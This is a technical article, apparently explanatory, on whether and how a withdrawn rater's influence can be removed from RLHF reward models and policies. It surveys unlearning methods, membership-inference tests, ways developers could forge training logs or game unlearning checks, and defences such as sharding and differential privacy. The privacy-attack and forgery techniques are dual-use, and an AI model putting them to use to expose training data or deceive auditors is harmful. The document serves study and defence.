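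A small β magnifies a rater's influence. With β at 1, removing the ten votes would change the share of responses in style A from 60% to 59.6%, the same change as in the reward model's predictions. With β at 0.1, a mild majority preference leads the policy to write almost all its responses in the preferred style, and this can happen even when the preference depends on one rater.

A small β also magnifies mistakes in correcting the reward model. On the rare topic, the influence function's estimate of 0.32 for the gap would make the policy favour A by about 25 to 1, while the one-step correction's estimate of −0.77 would make it favour B by about 2,200 to 1. A clean retrain favours B by 57.7 to 1.

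The developer may have little reason of its own to retrain the policy. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) shows that a policy trained on the wrong scores falls short of the best possible result under the right scores by β times the KL divergence between the ideal policies for the two sets of scores. That shortfall is about 0.06 points of reward for the rater with 200 votes and about 0.000025 for the rater with ten. The second is far too small to notice, so any reason to retrain for her would have to come from the law or from what the developer promised her.

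### Why real training is messier

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves that the RLHF objective has exactly one best solution, so the ideal policy does not depend on where training begins. In theory, a developer could keep training the old policy against the corrected reward model and end up with the same policy as a clean retrain would produce.

This works only if the KL penalty still measures drift from the original starting model. If the developer measures it from the old policy instead, the old policy's odds become the starting odds in the formula. For the rater with 200 votes, the corrected gap is zero, so the new odds are 57.7 × 1, and the extra training removes nothing. For the rater with ten votes, the new odds are 57.7 × 48.7, or about 2,800 to 1, much further from the clean retrain than before.

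Real training also stops before it reaches the ideal policy. A developer might end a run when test scores stop improving or the computing budget runs out. Suppose a run covers 90% of the distance to the ideal policy, measured in the logarithm of the odds. After the rater with 200 votes withdraws, the ideal policy has even odds of writing in style A. A clean retrain starts at even odds and stays there. Training that continues from the old policy starts at 57.7 to 1 and stops at 1.5 to 1, so the model still writes in style A 60% of the time.

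Another obstacle is that the policy learns from its own responses. On the rare topic, the old policy writes in style B about once in 59,000 responses. If it wrote 1,000 more, there would be a 98% chance that none was in style B, leaving the corrected reward model with no response in that style to score higher. A clean retrain would avoid this problem because the starting model writes in style B half the time.

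Even a run from the right starting model may not reach the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a model cannot represent that policy exactly, a small β pushes training to concentrate on a few outputs. Two runs might settle on different outputs for reasons unrelated to the rater. Lambert notes that some developers adjust the KL penalty during a run, so changing the reward model could change the penalty too.

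If each training round starts from the previous round's policy and measures drift from it, the odds from successive rounds multiply. A rater who took part only in the first round contributed to the factor of 57.7, and retraining only the second round leaves that factor in place. To remove her influence, the developer has to go back to the model from before her first comparison and repeat each round in order, reusing the other raters' comparisons.

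A single round takes a manageable amount of compute, about 27 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter policy in the earlier rough calculation. Each further round adds to the total, and the developer also has to test every new policy before releasing it.

### An experiment that changes both models

Liu and colleagues came closest to carrying a change in the reward model through to the policy. They unlearned comparisons to improve a policy's bad answers.

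They took policies trained by ordinary RLHF and had each one answer 500 prompts. An existing reward model scored the answers, and the researchers set the cut-off for a bad answer after judging a sample of 50. Between 24% and 29% of the answers fell below it. For each bad answer, they searched for comparisons that were close to it in the reward model's internal features and could be combined to approximate it. For example, when one policy recommended leggings or high-rise jeans for a job interview at a coffee shop, the search found a comparison in which a rater had preferred similar advice about casual clothes. In total, the method selected roughly 2% of the comparisons used to train each reward model.

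In the first phase, the researchers used gradient ascent to make the reward model unlearn those comparisons. In the second, they trained the old policy further. They rewarded it for high scores from the edited reward model on the prompts it had answered badly, and penalised it for departing from its old behaviour on the others.

They tested the method on dialogue, with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and on summaries of online posts. The models had 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to its starting model's, before and after the two phases. PPO and ReMax are the reinforcement-learning algorithms that produced the original policies.

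| Task and model | PPO, before → after | ReMax, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, OPT-1.3B | 68.0% → 78.5% | 66.9% → 76.1% |
| Dialogue, Pythia-2.8B | 67.5% → 76.5% | 66.8% → 80.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 70.4% → 79.2% | 71.2% → 80.4% |
| Summaries, Llama-2-7B | 68.4% → 72.5% | 67.9% → 78.1% |

The gains were similar, at 6 to 13 percentage points, when reward models rather than GPT-4 judged the answers. The method's second phase needed about 3% as much data as the original reinforcement learning.

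However, it has a basic flaw as a way to honour a withdrawal. On prompts that the old policy answered well, the second phase offers no reward and only penalises change, so the ideal result there is the old policy. If a withdrawn rater's choices had helped to produce those good answers, her influence would remain. Liu and colleagues intended this. They chose not to retrain partly because retraining would remove the selected comparisons' influence from the whole policy, including where it was useful, but removing all of that influence is the purpose of retraining when a rater has withdrawn.

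Dropping the penalty would not solve the problem, because the policies became worse overall when the researchers tried it. GPT-4 preferred the new answers on the bad prompts 84% to 92% of the time, up from 73% to 81% with the penalty, but across all 500 prompts it preferred them only 32% to 46% of the time. Training had fitted the policies too closely to a small set of prompts. To remove a rater's influence, a developer would need to use a wide range of prompts and measure drift from a clean starting model, which amounts to running the reinforcement learning again.

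### What exact unlearning can do in a small problem

Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2026) prove in *Exact Unlearning in Reinforcement Learning* that a reinforcement learning system can unlearn a user's data exactly without being retrained every time someone leaves. The system they study is far simpler than a language model. It serves one user per episode, chooses from a fixed list of actions and keeps a table of what happened in each situation. It could be a shop's recommendation system, where the situation is the last few items a customer chose and the action is recommending the next one.

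Their method adds random noise to the system's running totals from the start of training. Suppose the true total for some event is 600 and the noisy total is 604. If one user leaves, the true total might fall to 599, but noise could also have turned 599 into 604. The method compares how likely 604 is under each true total, then randomly chooses whether to keep it, with the odds set so that the final result has the right distribution. Usually it keeps the noisy total. Otherwise, it changes the total and retrains from a later point in the sequence.

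The totals form a binary tree, with each total combining two smaller ones. For a million users, the method needs to check only about 20 totals per withdrawal. The theorem gives the probability of retraining as ρ × √(2 log₂ T), where T is the number of users and ρ limits how much one user can change the distribution of results. With a million users and ρ at 0.01, this is about 6%. Halving ρ halves that probability but requires more noise and doubles one term in the bound on how much worse the system performs while it learns.

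The result is exact in the same sense as before, except that the method replaces the departing user with a dummy user instead of removing her. The method also needs a lot of storage. With 100 situations, ten actions and five steps per user, each total contains 510,000 numbers, and the tree for a million users would hold at least 500 billion numbers.

A language model can encounter too many situations to list in a table. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token texts. Systems this large have to generalise from one situation to another, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora leave exact unlearning for such systems as an open problem.

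The theorem also assumes that each user directly affects the system through a single episode. In RLHF, a rater whose choices helped to train a reward model can affect the score of every response in the reinforcement-learning run. Removing her would change all the episodes at once, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem better fits a system that learns directly from each user's clicks, as long as the developer added the noise from the beginning.

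### One stage fewer with DPO

After a withdrawal, a developer that used DPO can leave out the rater's comparisons and repeat one training stage instead of two. By the same rough calculation, with 8 billion parameters and 40,000 comparisons, this would take under four GPU-hours, compared with about 30 to retrain a reward model and a policy. In the ideal case, both methods produce the same policy, so the odds in the first table also apply to DPO.

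The developer still has to check whether the rater's choices helped train the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues recommend starting from the model that wrote the responses in the comparisons. If it isn't available, they first train a substitute on the responses that raters preferred. A rater's choices then affect the policy through both the substitute and DPO, so repeating only the DPO stage would leave their effect on the substitute in place.

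DPO also allows the lower-compute editing methods to be applied directly to the policy, where they have the same weaknesses as in a reward model. They also face a problem specific to DPO. Its loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses, and Lambert points out that training can widen this margin while making both less likely. If a rater's chosen response became less likely during training, gradient ascent on her comparison would tend to lower its probability again, which could move it further from its value in the starting model.

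Any training after DPO makes removal harder. If the developer later trained the policy on mathematics, a clean retrain has to repeat that stage too. The results of editing methods that use only the removed data also depend on the order of the stages. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, some pairs of models gave nearly identical predictions before unlearning but diverged once it began. A developer therefore can't tell from a policy's current behaviour how an edit will change it.

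### Models built from the policy and its scores

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, covers rejection sampling as one of the stages of modern training. In this stage, a model generates several responses to each prompt, and the reward model selects the best for further training. The resulting dataset contains only text, with no rater IDs, so the developer can trace a rater's influence only if it recorded which reward model made each selection.

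Selection can erase a small influence or greatly enlarge it. In the one-parameter example, a reward model with a gap of 0.389 selects style A as consistently as one with a gap of 0.405, so removing the ten votes would not change any selection. On the rare topic, removing seven votes would reverse every choice between the two styles. Rescoring 100,000 responses with an 8-billion-parameter reward model would take only about one GPU-hour, but if the selections changed, the developer would also have to retrain every model trained on the old selections.

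A distilled model, which learns to match a teacher model's probabilities, also learns the teacher's odds between styles. If the teacher favours A by 57.7 to 1, a student that matches it exactly will too, and will still do so after the developer deletes or corrects the teacher.

Removing text that mentions the rater's preference from the teacher's output might not prevent this. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a teacher can pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to it. They instructed a model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student became more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

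The effect seems fragile, however. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals and models. One model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After it was trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% without those instructions. The effect also depended on LoRA, which reduces computation by training only a small set of added weights, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not test their explanation there.

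An instruction to love wolves is also a much stronger influence than the preference of one rater among thousands, and neither team tested an influence that weak. A rater's influence is more likely to reach a student through ordinary distillation, where the teacher's preferences are visible in its answers.

**Successor models.** A developer may start its next model from the current policy to avoid repeating earlier training. The successor starts with the old odds of 57.7 to 1, and later training on other subjects may do little to change them. To remove the rater's influence, the developer has to return to the last version that predates her data and repeat all the training done since. A withdrawal two years after a rater's comparisons entered training could therefore require far more work than one after two months, even if both raters had the same effect on the reward model.

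**Released weights.** A company can replace a model that runs on its own servers for every user at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but it can't replace weights that people have already downloaded. It can publish a corrected version and ask users to switch, but the old copies will keep working, and their owners may already have trained further models from them.

Publishing a corrected version could even expose the rater's influence. Anyone with both versions could apply the formula in reverse to each and compare the results. Ideally, this would show exactly how much her withdrawal had changed the gap between two responses, but random differences between training runs would probably hide the effect of an ordinary rater. They would be less likely to hide a reversal on a topic she had judged almost alone.

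## Can anyone check that the influence is gone?

Nobody can confirm from the finished model alone that the influence is gone. Statistical tests can sometimes show that a model learned from particular comparisons, but they cannot rule it out. An auditor who can inspect the developer's data and repeat the training can establish much more, if the developer supplies the right files.

### What each party can see

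A rater can usually see only the chatbot's answers. She cannot query the reward model behind it, and she may not have copies of the comparisons she judged. The developer has the data, the code and the weights. If it kept rater IDs, it can retrain from scratch without her comparisons and know that it has done so, but it may struggle to convince anyone else. How much an outside auditor can establish depends on the access the developer or the law gives them.

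| Who checks | What they can usually see | What they could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | The product's answers, and her comparisons if she kept copies | In rare cases, that a model learned from her data |
| Auditor with the models only | The weights and outputs of the reward model and policy | That a model learned from certain comparisons, if they left a strong trace |
| Auditor with full records | The models, datasets, code and training logs | That the training on record left her out and produced this model |
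| Developer | Everything | To others, only what an auditor can confirm |

### Testing for one comparison

Membership inference works because a model usually fits the records it trained on slightly better than similar records it didn't train on. The technique also matters for whether a model counts as anonymous under EU law.

*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (Feng, Kasa and colleagues, 2024) describes PREMIA, a test for whether a developer trained a model on particular preference data. It compares the policy with a reference model, ideally the one the policy started from. For each response in a comparison, PREMIA divides the policy's probability by the reference model's, then subtracts the rejected response's ratio from the chosen one's. If training made the chosen response 1.5 times as likely and the rejected one 0.7 times as likely, the comparison scores 0.8. A high score suggests that the developer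 trained on that comparison.

The researchers tested PREMIA on nine models with up to 7 billion parameters. They trained each with DPO and with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. One dataset paired answers from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and labeled the answer with more votes as preferred. The other paired film reviews based on IMDB and labeled the positive one as preferred. The table gives the AUROC for some of the models. AUROC is the chance that the test scores a random training comparison above a random unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

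| Model | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Open-llama-7b | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

DPO leaks more because it directly widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, which is almost exactly what PREMIA measures. With PPO, the comparisons affect the policy only through the reward model's scores. The IMDB figures for larger models are probably low because the task was easy. Mistral-7B learned to pick the preferred review over 90% of the time within a fifth of one pass through the data, so it had little need to memorise individual pairs.

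A tester needs the probabilities that the policy assigns to chosen and rejected responses, which a rater with an ordinary chatbot account may not have, but does not need the exact starting model. When Feng and colleagues tested Open-llama-7b against the 3-billion-parameter version, the Stack Exchange score fell only from 0.91 to 0.88. They describe their results as a practical upper bound on what an attacker could achieve. Because their datasets contain only vote totals and sentiment, the experiment tests for records rather than for individual raters' choices.

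A more demanding method, LiRA, trains many extra models, some with a given record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. *Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks*, presented at ICLR 2026, adapts it to preference data under the name LiRA-J. The paper reports privacy risks across a range of datasets and model families and examines how the training method and regularisation affect them.

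*Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference* (2024) notes that tests of this kind can take several times as much compute as training the target model. For the 8-billion-parameter reward model in the earlier rough calculation, training 64 extra models would take under 200 GPU-hours. A developer could manage that, but a clean retrain would take less than three GPU-hours.

### What reinforcement learning hides

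In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues asked whether a model would reproduce its training examples, which is a stricter test than whether it had used them. They gave a 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini model the start of a synthetic Python program. They counted an example as memorised if the model wrote a near-copy of the next part and a control model that had never seen the example did not.

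Hayes and colleagues found that the model memorised 17.6% of the examples when fine-tuned on them directly, but 0.9% when the examples reached the policy only through a reward model. With IPO, a close relative of DPO, two models from Google's Gemma family memorised 18% and 20%, though the comparison is loose because these were different models.

In one set of examples, the researchers gave a "good" label to programs containing invented personal file paths. Reward models trained on this set scored those programs clearly higher than the rest, while one trained without it scored both kinds about the same. Yet the policy trained against one of these reward models reproduced none of the file paths. An auditor should therefore ask for access to the reward model, because testing only the policy could miss obvious traces.

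A comparison can also change a policy's behavior even when nobody can learn anything about that comparison from the policy's answers. In the rare-topic example, one rater's seven votes were enough to make the ideal policy write almost entirely in style A. A reader could see that preference in the answers but couldn't tell from them whose votes had caused it.

Better tests may find traces that current ones miss. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) trained a language model on maths problems with reinforcement learning. The training shifted the log-probabilities of solutions to training problems and unseen problems by almost the same amount, with a gap below 0.01, compared with 0.16 after ordinary fine-tuning, but it substantially changed the model's internal representations. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Tao, 2026) reports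 that older tests did little better than guessing on data used in reinforcement learning, while a new test could detect it. *GRPO Privacy Is at Risk* (Liu, 2025) also inferred training data from a model's behaviour after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Such rewards differ from human preferences, but the result is still a reason to interpret PREMIA's low scores for PPO cautiously.

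### From one comparison to one rater

Suppose a test flags 55% of the comparisons a developer used and 50% of those it didn't. One flag means almost nothing, but a tester can count the flags across all of a rater's comparisons. The number of independent records needed to tell the two cases apart, with a 5% chance of error each way, is:

n = ( 1.645 × ( √(0.5 × 0.5) + √(0.55 × 0.45) ) / (0.55 − 0.50) )² ≈ 1,080

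The figure 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve. With 1,080 records, the tester would expect 540 flags if the developer had left out the rater's data and 594 if it had used the data, and would set the cutoff at 567.

The median annotator in Meta's dataset contributed 67 judgements, for which the expected counts are 33.5 and 36.9. A tester who set the threshold halfway between them would be wrong about a third of the time. Splitting each judgement into three comparisons would not triple the evidence, because all three share a prompt and a chosen response. The roughly 20 crowdworkers who did most of Anthropic's early work contributed about 1,760 helpfulness comparisons each, which would have been enough.

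The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on the quality of the test. If PREMIA's scores follow bell curves of equal width, detecting the data in Mistral-7B trained with DPO would take fewer than ten comparisons on Stack Exchange and about 430 on IMDB. With PPO, it would take about 2,800 on Stack Exchange and 8,000 on IMDB. A typical rater therefore has a realistic chance of detecting her data only in a model trained with DPO, and only if she or an auditor can obtain the probabilities.

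Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues came closer to testing for all of a person's data in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned models on emails, online comments and news articles, then used other samples of an author's writing to test whether that author's work was in the training data. Their test averaged how much more probability the fine-tuned model assigned to those samples than a reference model did. It was nearly perfect in some cases and worked best for authors who had contributed a lot or whose writing was unusual.

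A rater's clicks leave much less to detect, because she didn't write the responses and they don't carry her style. An equivalent test would check whether a reward model agrees with her new choices more often than it would have without her data. That difference could be small. In OpenAI's InstructGPT experiment, agreement was 72.4% with the data from a whole group of perhaps eight people and 69.6% without it. Telling those rates apart with a 5% chance of error each way would take about 2,800 new choices.

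These calculations assume that the tester knows how often the test wrongly flags records that were not used in training. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that an outsider cannot know this for a commercial model. Measuring it would require training the same model without the disputed data, and the outsider has neither the rest of the dataset nor the training code. Testing on newer text that the developer could not have used does not solve the problem, since the model may respond differently simply because the topics and dates have changed.

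One recommended method is to plant random data in advance. A publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article, then compare the probability a model assigns to that number with the probabilities it assigns to alternatives. If the model never saw the real number, that number has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten of 1,000 candidates. A rater who writes reasons for her choices could do something similar. In principle, she could also choose between the responses in some pairs by coin toss and record the results. A model that had not learned from those choices would agree with half of them on average. But random choices make bad ratings, and if training raised agreement only to 55%, she would need about 1,080 of them to detect the change.

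Even a well-calibrated test produces many false alarms if most developers behave honestly. Suppose 1,000 raters withdraw and a lab fails to remove the data of 20 of them. A test with false-positive and false-negative rates of 5% would correctly flag 19 of the 20 and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980, so nearly three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's positive results also became much less reliable when only a small share of the tested records had been in the training data and the models had not overfitted.

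### When a test finds nothing

Failing to detect a rater's data does not prove that the developer removed it. With 67 comparisons, the test above would miss about a third of raters whose data the developer had used. A different test might also detect data that this one missed. *Order of Magnitude Speedups for LLM Membership Inference* compares such a test to a unit test in software, which reveals a problem if it fails but doesn't rule out other problems if it passes.

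An auditor can learn more by testing the unlearning method than by testing a single model. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) randomly put half of a set of candidate batches into the training data, trained a model, and then ran the unlearning method on those batches. The auditor guessed from the result which batches had been included. If the method worked perfectly, the guesses would be right about half the time. Over many repetitions, any accuracy above half gives a minimum value for ε, the limit on how far an unlearned model can differ from one retrained without those batches.

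On image and text models, methods with a proven guarantee gave very small minimum values, consistent with what their designers had promised. Methods without one, including gradient ascent and a Hessian-based correction, often gave values above 50. At that level, some results could be about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely from one procedure as from the other, so the definition offers almost no protection. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' test can refute a developer's promise but not confirm it. The auditor must also run the training and unlearning repeatedly, which a rater cannot do.

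### Why the weights cannot settle it

Removing the rater who split her votes 120 to 80 left the score gap in the one-parameter reward model unchanged, so nobody could tell from the finished model whether she had taken part. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) make the same argument about neural networks in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Different datasets can produce the same weights, so the weights alone cannot prove that a developer unlearned anything.

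Such a rater's influence may nonetheless be gone. If retraining without her data would give exactly the same weights, she loses nothing when the developer keeps them. But formal definitions of unlearning concern the whole range of models that a procedure could produce, so examining one model can't show whether the procedure meets them.

A developer might offer a training log as evidence instead. Training processes records in small batches, and each step changes the weights by the average of the changes that the batch's records would each produce alone. If the log contains the batches and the weights after each step, a verifier can repeat a step and check the result. Thudi and colleagues showed how to forge such a log. The developer keeps the saved weights but replaces every batch containing a withdrawn record with one that lacks it and produces nearly the same step. On a small network that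 recognises handwritten digits, the substitute batches reproduced the true weights to within about 0.000001 when each batch had 1,000 records.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a careful verifier would catch these forgeries. Even honest repetitions differ slightly, because computers round their sums and may add numbers in a different order. But the forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger than those differences, so a verifier could set the tolerance between the two. Better forgeries may be possible, although the researchers suspect finding exact ones is computationally infeasible even for simple models such as logistic regression.

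Preference data could make forgery easier. If two raters judged the same pair and chose the same response, their comparisons are identical apart from the ID, and a developer could substitute one for the other without any error. The verifier would then need to check that no comparison appears twice in the same pass through the data.

Dishonest developers can also defeat tests of a model's behaviour. In *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found ways to pass both types of existing verification method while retaining information from the data that was meant to be forgotten. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) notes that a developer controls the training data and the logs, and can fine-tune the final model to pass a check. A withdrawal makes this easier because it identifies the comparisons that the rater is likely to test. The developer could adjust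 the model on those comparisons and leave her influence on similar ones in place.

### Checking the process

The alternative is to check what the developer did. The simplest tool is a hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters a single rating. Suppose a lab publishes the hash of its dataset before training and, after a rater withdraws, gives an auditor the old and new files. The auditor can confirm that the old file is the original and that the new one lacks only that rater's rows. But the hash does not show which file the lab trained on, or whether another dataset contains a copy of her ratings.

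A signed training log records which data was used at each step of training the model. The signature shows who produced the log and that nobody has altered it since. The lab could still sign a false log, so the auditor has to repeat some of the steps. Suppose a rater's 67 comparisons fell in 67 different batches and the lab forged all the steps that used them. If the auditor repeats a random tenth of the log, and any forged step fails the check, the chance of missing every forgery is 0.9⁶⁷, or less than 0.1%.

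Keeping such a log takes a lot of storage. At two bytes per weight, saving an 8-billion-parameter model after each of 1,000 steps takes 16 terabytes. If the lab trains only 42 million added weights, as Min and colleagues did, the log takes 84 gigabytes.

The auditor can repeat the reward model's clean retrain from the raw ratings and compare the result with the model that the lab says it retrained. This is the most convincing check that is practical now, because retraining a reward model takes little computation. Small rounding differences can grow over a full run, so the weights may not match unless the auditor uses the same hardware and software. If the auditor can't do that, they can check the training log step by step, or train several models and see whether the lab's scores fall within the normal variation.

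The auditor also has to check that the starting model never learned from the rater, which may mean auditing earlier models. The lab must then use the model that the auditor approved. Comparing hashes of the weights on the lab's servers with those of the approved model would help, but only for as long as the auditor keeps checking.

With a zero-knowledge proof, a lab could show that it had retrained correctly without revealing its data or weights. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the lab first commits to a dataset, fixing its contents without publishing them. Each record has a hidden bit that switches it on or off. After a withdrawal, the lab switches off the rater's records, retrains, and produces a proof that the new model came from the remaining data. Verifiable random numbers choose the batches, so the lab cannot hand-pick records to stand in for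 the removed ones. The system also checks for remaining records whose effect on the weights is suspiciously close to that of a removed one.

The proof covers the calculation but not where the data came from. If a lab had entered the same person's comparisons under two rater numbers and excluded only one, the proof would still be valid.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation a proof requires. Wang and colleagues built and benchmarked a version of their system, but nobody appears to have published how much computation it would take to prove a full training run for a reward model with billions of weights. A prover that handled a billion operations per second would need more than 120 years for the 4 × 10¹⁸ operations in the 8-billion-parameter example, so a practical proof would need large shortcuts. Trusted hardware, a sealed part of a processor that can sign a statement about the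 program it ran, would avoid most of this computation. The auditor would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and would still need to know that the lab had given the chip the right data.

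## Can training be planned so that withdrawal is easier?

Developers can plan for withdrawal. The simplest plan, which is probably the best for most of them, is to wait a few weeks before training on new comparisons, then retrain every few months without data from people who have withdrawn. Researchers have also designed training methods that confine each person's data to one part of a model or limit its effect from the start. These methods suit some situations, but they tend to leave the policy uncorrected or to lose a lot of quality when each rater supplies many comparisons.

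### Splitting raters among several reward models

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed dividing a training set into parts, called shards, and training a separate model on each. The models vote on the answer. When someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained that person's data. For preference data, a developer could divide its raters into 20 groups, train a reward model on each group's comparisons and average the 20 scores.

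For sharding to make withdrawal easier, the developer has to divide the data by rater. If it assigned individual comparisons to shards at random, the 67 judgements of the median annotator in Meta's dataset would be spread across about 19 of the 20 shards, and removing her data would mean retraining almost everything.

Sharding saves less retraining as more raters withdraw. If k raters withdraw at random, the expected number of reward models to retrain is 20 × (1 − 0.95^k).

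| Raters who withdraw together | Reward models to retrain, out of 20 | Training saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% |
| 10 | about 8 | 60% |
| 50 | 18 or 19 | 8% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stopped saving time once the number of requests reached about three times the number of shards. A developer can retrain fewer models if it can predict who will withdraw and group their data in the same shards. Bourtoule and colleagues simulated a company operating in several jurisdictions that arranged its data by how likely people in each were to request deletion. If all ten withdrawals came from the same four shards, the developer would retrain at most four reward models instead of about eight.

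Splitting the data into shards lowers accuracy because each model learns from only part of it. In experiments with 20 shards, where each model saw a twentieth of the data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on simple tasks but by about 19 points on ImageNet, a harder image-recognition test. Starting from an already trained model cut the ImageNet loss to about two points. Reward models usually start from a trained language model, so the two-point loss is probably the better guide for them.

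*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that combining several reward models almost always worked better than using one, although plain averaging still rewarded bad responses when a quarter of the labels were wrong. The experiments did not train each reward model on labels from a different group of raters.

The policy is a bigger problem because it trains on the average of all 20 scores. It therefore depends on every rater, and retraining one reward model does not correct it. Sharding also increases the compute needed to train the policy. In the rough calculation for models with 8 billion weights, reinforcement learning took about 27 GPU-hours with one reward model. Scoring every response with 20 of them would raise that to about 111. The developer would use 84 extra GPU-hours on each policy to save less than three when someone withdraws.

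Later versions of sharding are designed to make withdrawal take effect immediately. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, divide each shard into slices and train small added layers on them in turn. With four slices, the first layer is trained on slice 1, the next on slices 1 and 2, and so on. If a rater in slice 3 withdraws, the developer switches off the third and fourth layers and keeps the rest. If the rater was in slice 1, the developer has to switch off all four. The method therefore trains several copies with the slices in different orders and uses whichever copy loses least. This would suit a service that cannot wait for a retrain, but switching off a layer also discards what it learned from people who have not withdrawn.

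### Limiting every rater's influence in advance

Differential privacy limits the effect of anyone's data before anyone withdraws. In the rater-level version, the following must hold for every rater and every set T of possible models:

P(training with her data gives a model in T) ≤ e^ε × P(training without her data gives a model in T) + δ

The same limit must also hold with the two cases swapped, as with approximate unlearning. But here it covers every rater from the moment training ends, and the developer does nothing to the model when a rater withdraws.

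*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes one way to limit each person's influence on a model. At each training step, the developer averages the weight updates computed from one person's records, scales the result down if it exceeds a fixed size, and adds random noise. A rater with 1,000 comparisons therefore has the same maximum effect on the weights in one step as a rater with ten.

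Many published methods protect only one comparison at a time, which gives much weaker protection to someone who has made many. With an ε of 0.1 per comparison, one comparison can change the chance of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. For a rater with 200 comparisons, the ε values add up to 20, which allows a factor of about 485 million and so guarantees almost nothing. Tighter calculations can lower this total for some training methods.

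Single choices can now be protected with less added randomness. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observe that reversing a choice changes a DPO update along only one direction, so their method, PrivDPO, adds randomness only there. If the model currently scores two responses equally, ordinary DPO pushes towards the chosen one with a strength of 0.5. With the privacy parameter ε set to 1, PrivDPO pushes towards it with a strength of 1.08 about 73% of the time and away from it equally hard the other 27%. The average is still 0.5, and over many comparisons the errors mostly cancel out.

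The same method does not work for protecting all of a rater's comparisons together. To give someone with 67 comparisons a total ε of 1, PrivDPO would have to push with a strength of about 67 for each comparison, and the push would be in the right direction only 50.4% of the time. The average push would still be 0.5, but the noise would be far larger.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, designed a method that hides everything a rater contributed. It measures how similar the raters' average gradients are and adds only enough noise to hide one rater within that range. In a summarisation test with 1,800 raters and 50 comparisons each, it needed about a quarter as much noise as the standard rater-level method at ε = 8, but slightly more at the stricter setting of ε = 1.

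| Method | What ε covers | ε | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivDPO (Jiang and colleagues) | One choice | 1 | Predicts 63.6% of test choices | 64.8% without privacy |
| DPO with standard noise (Jiang and colleagues) | One comparison, including its text | 16 | Predicts 55% of test choices | 64.8% without privacy |
| Rater-level reward model (Zhang and colleagues) | All of one rater's choices | 3 | Policy's summaries beat the starting model's 39% of the time | 50% would be a tie |
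| Rater-level reward model (Zhang and colleagues) | All of one rater's choices | 8 | Policy's summaries beat the starting model's 63% of the time | 50% would be a tie |

At ε = 3, training on the raters' choices produced worse summaries than not using the choices at all. At ε = 8, the choices improved the summaries, but the guarantee allows one rater to change the probability of a result by a factor of nearly 3,000. More raters would help, because the noise needed to hide one person's choices doesn't grow with the number of raters.

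The method is also most likely to leave out the ratings of people with unusual preferences, and average scores can hide this. To keep the noise low, it drops a rater from a training step if the change her ratings would make to the model is close to the changes from fewer than half the raters in the batch.

One large advantage of differential privacy over sharding is that it carries through to the policy. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, add noise only while training the reward model. Any policy trained on that model's scores has the same privacy limit without further noise, and so does any student distilled from that policy.

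This holds only if the comparisons affect the policy in no other way. Training the starting model on only the preferred responses before DPO would reveal the raters' choices, so Jiang and colleagues train it equally on both responses in each comparison.

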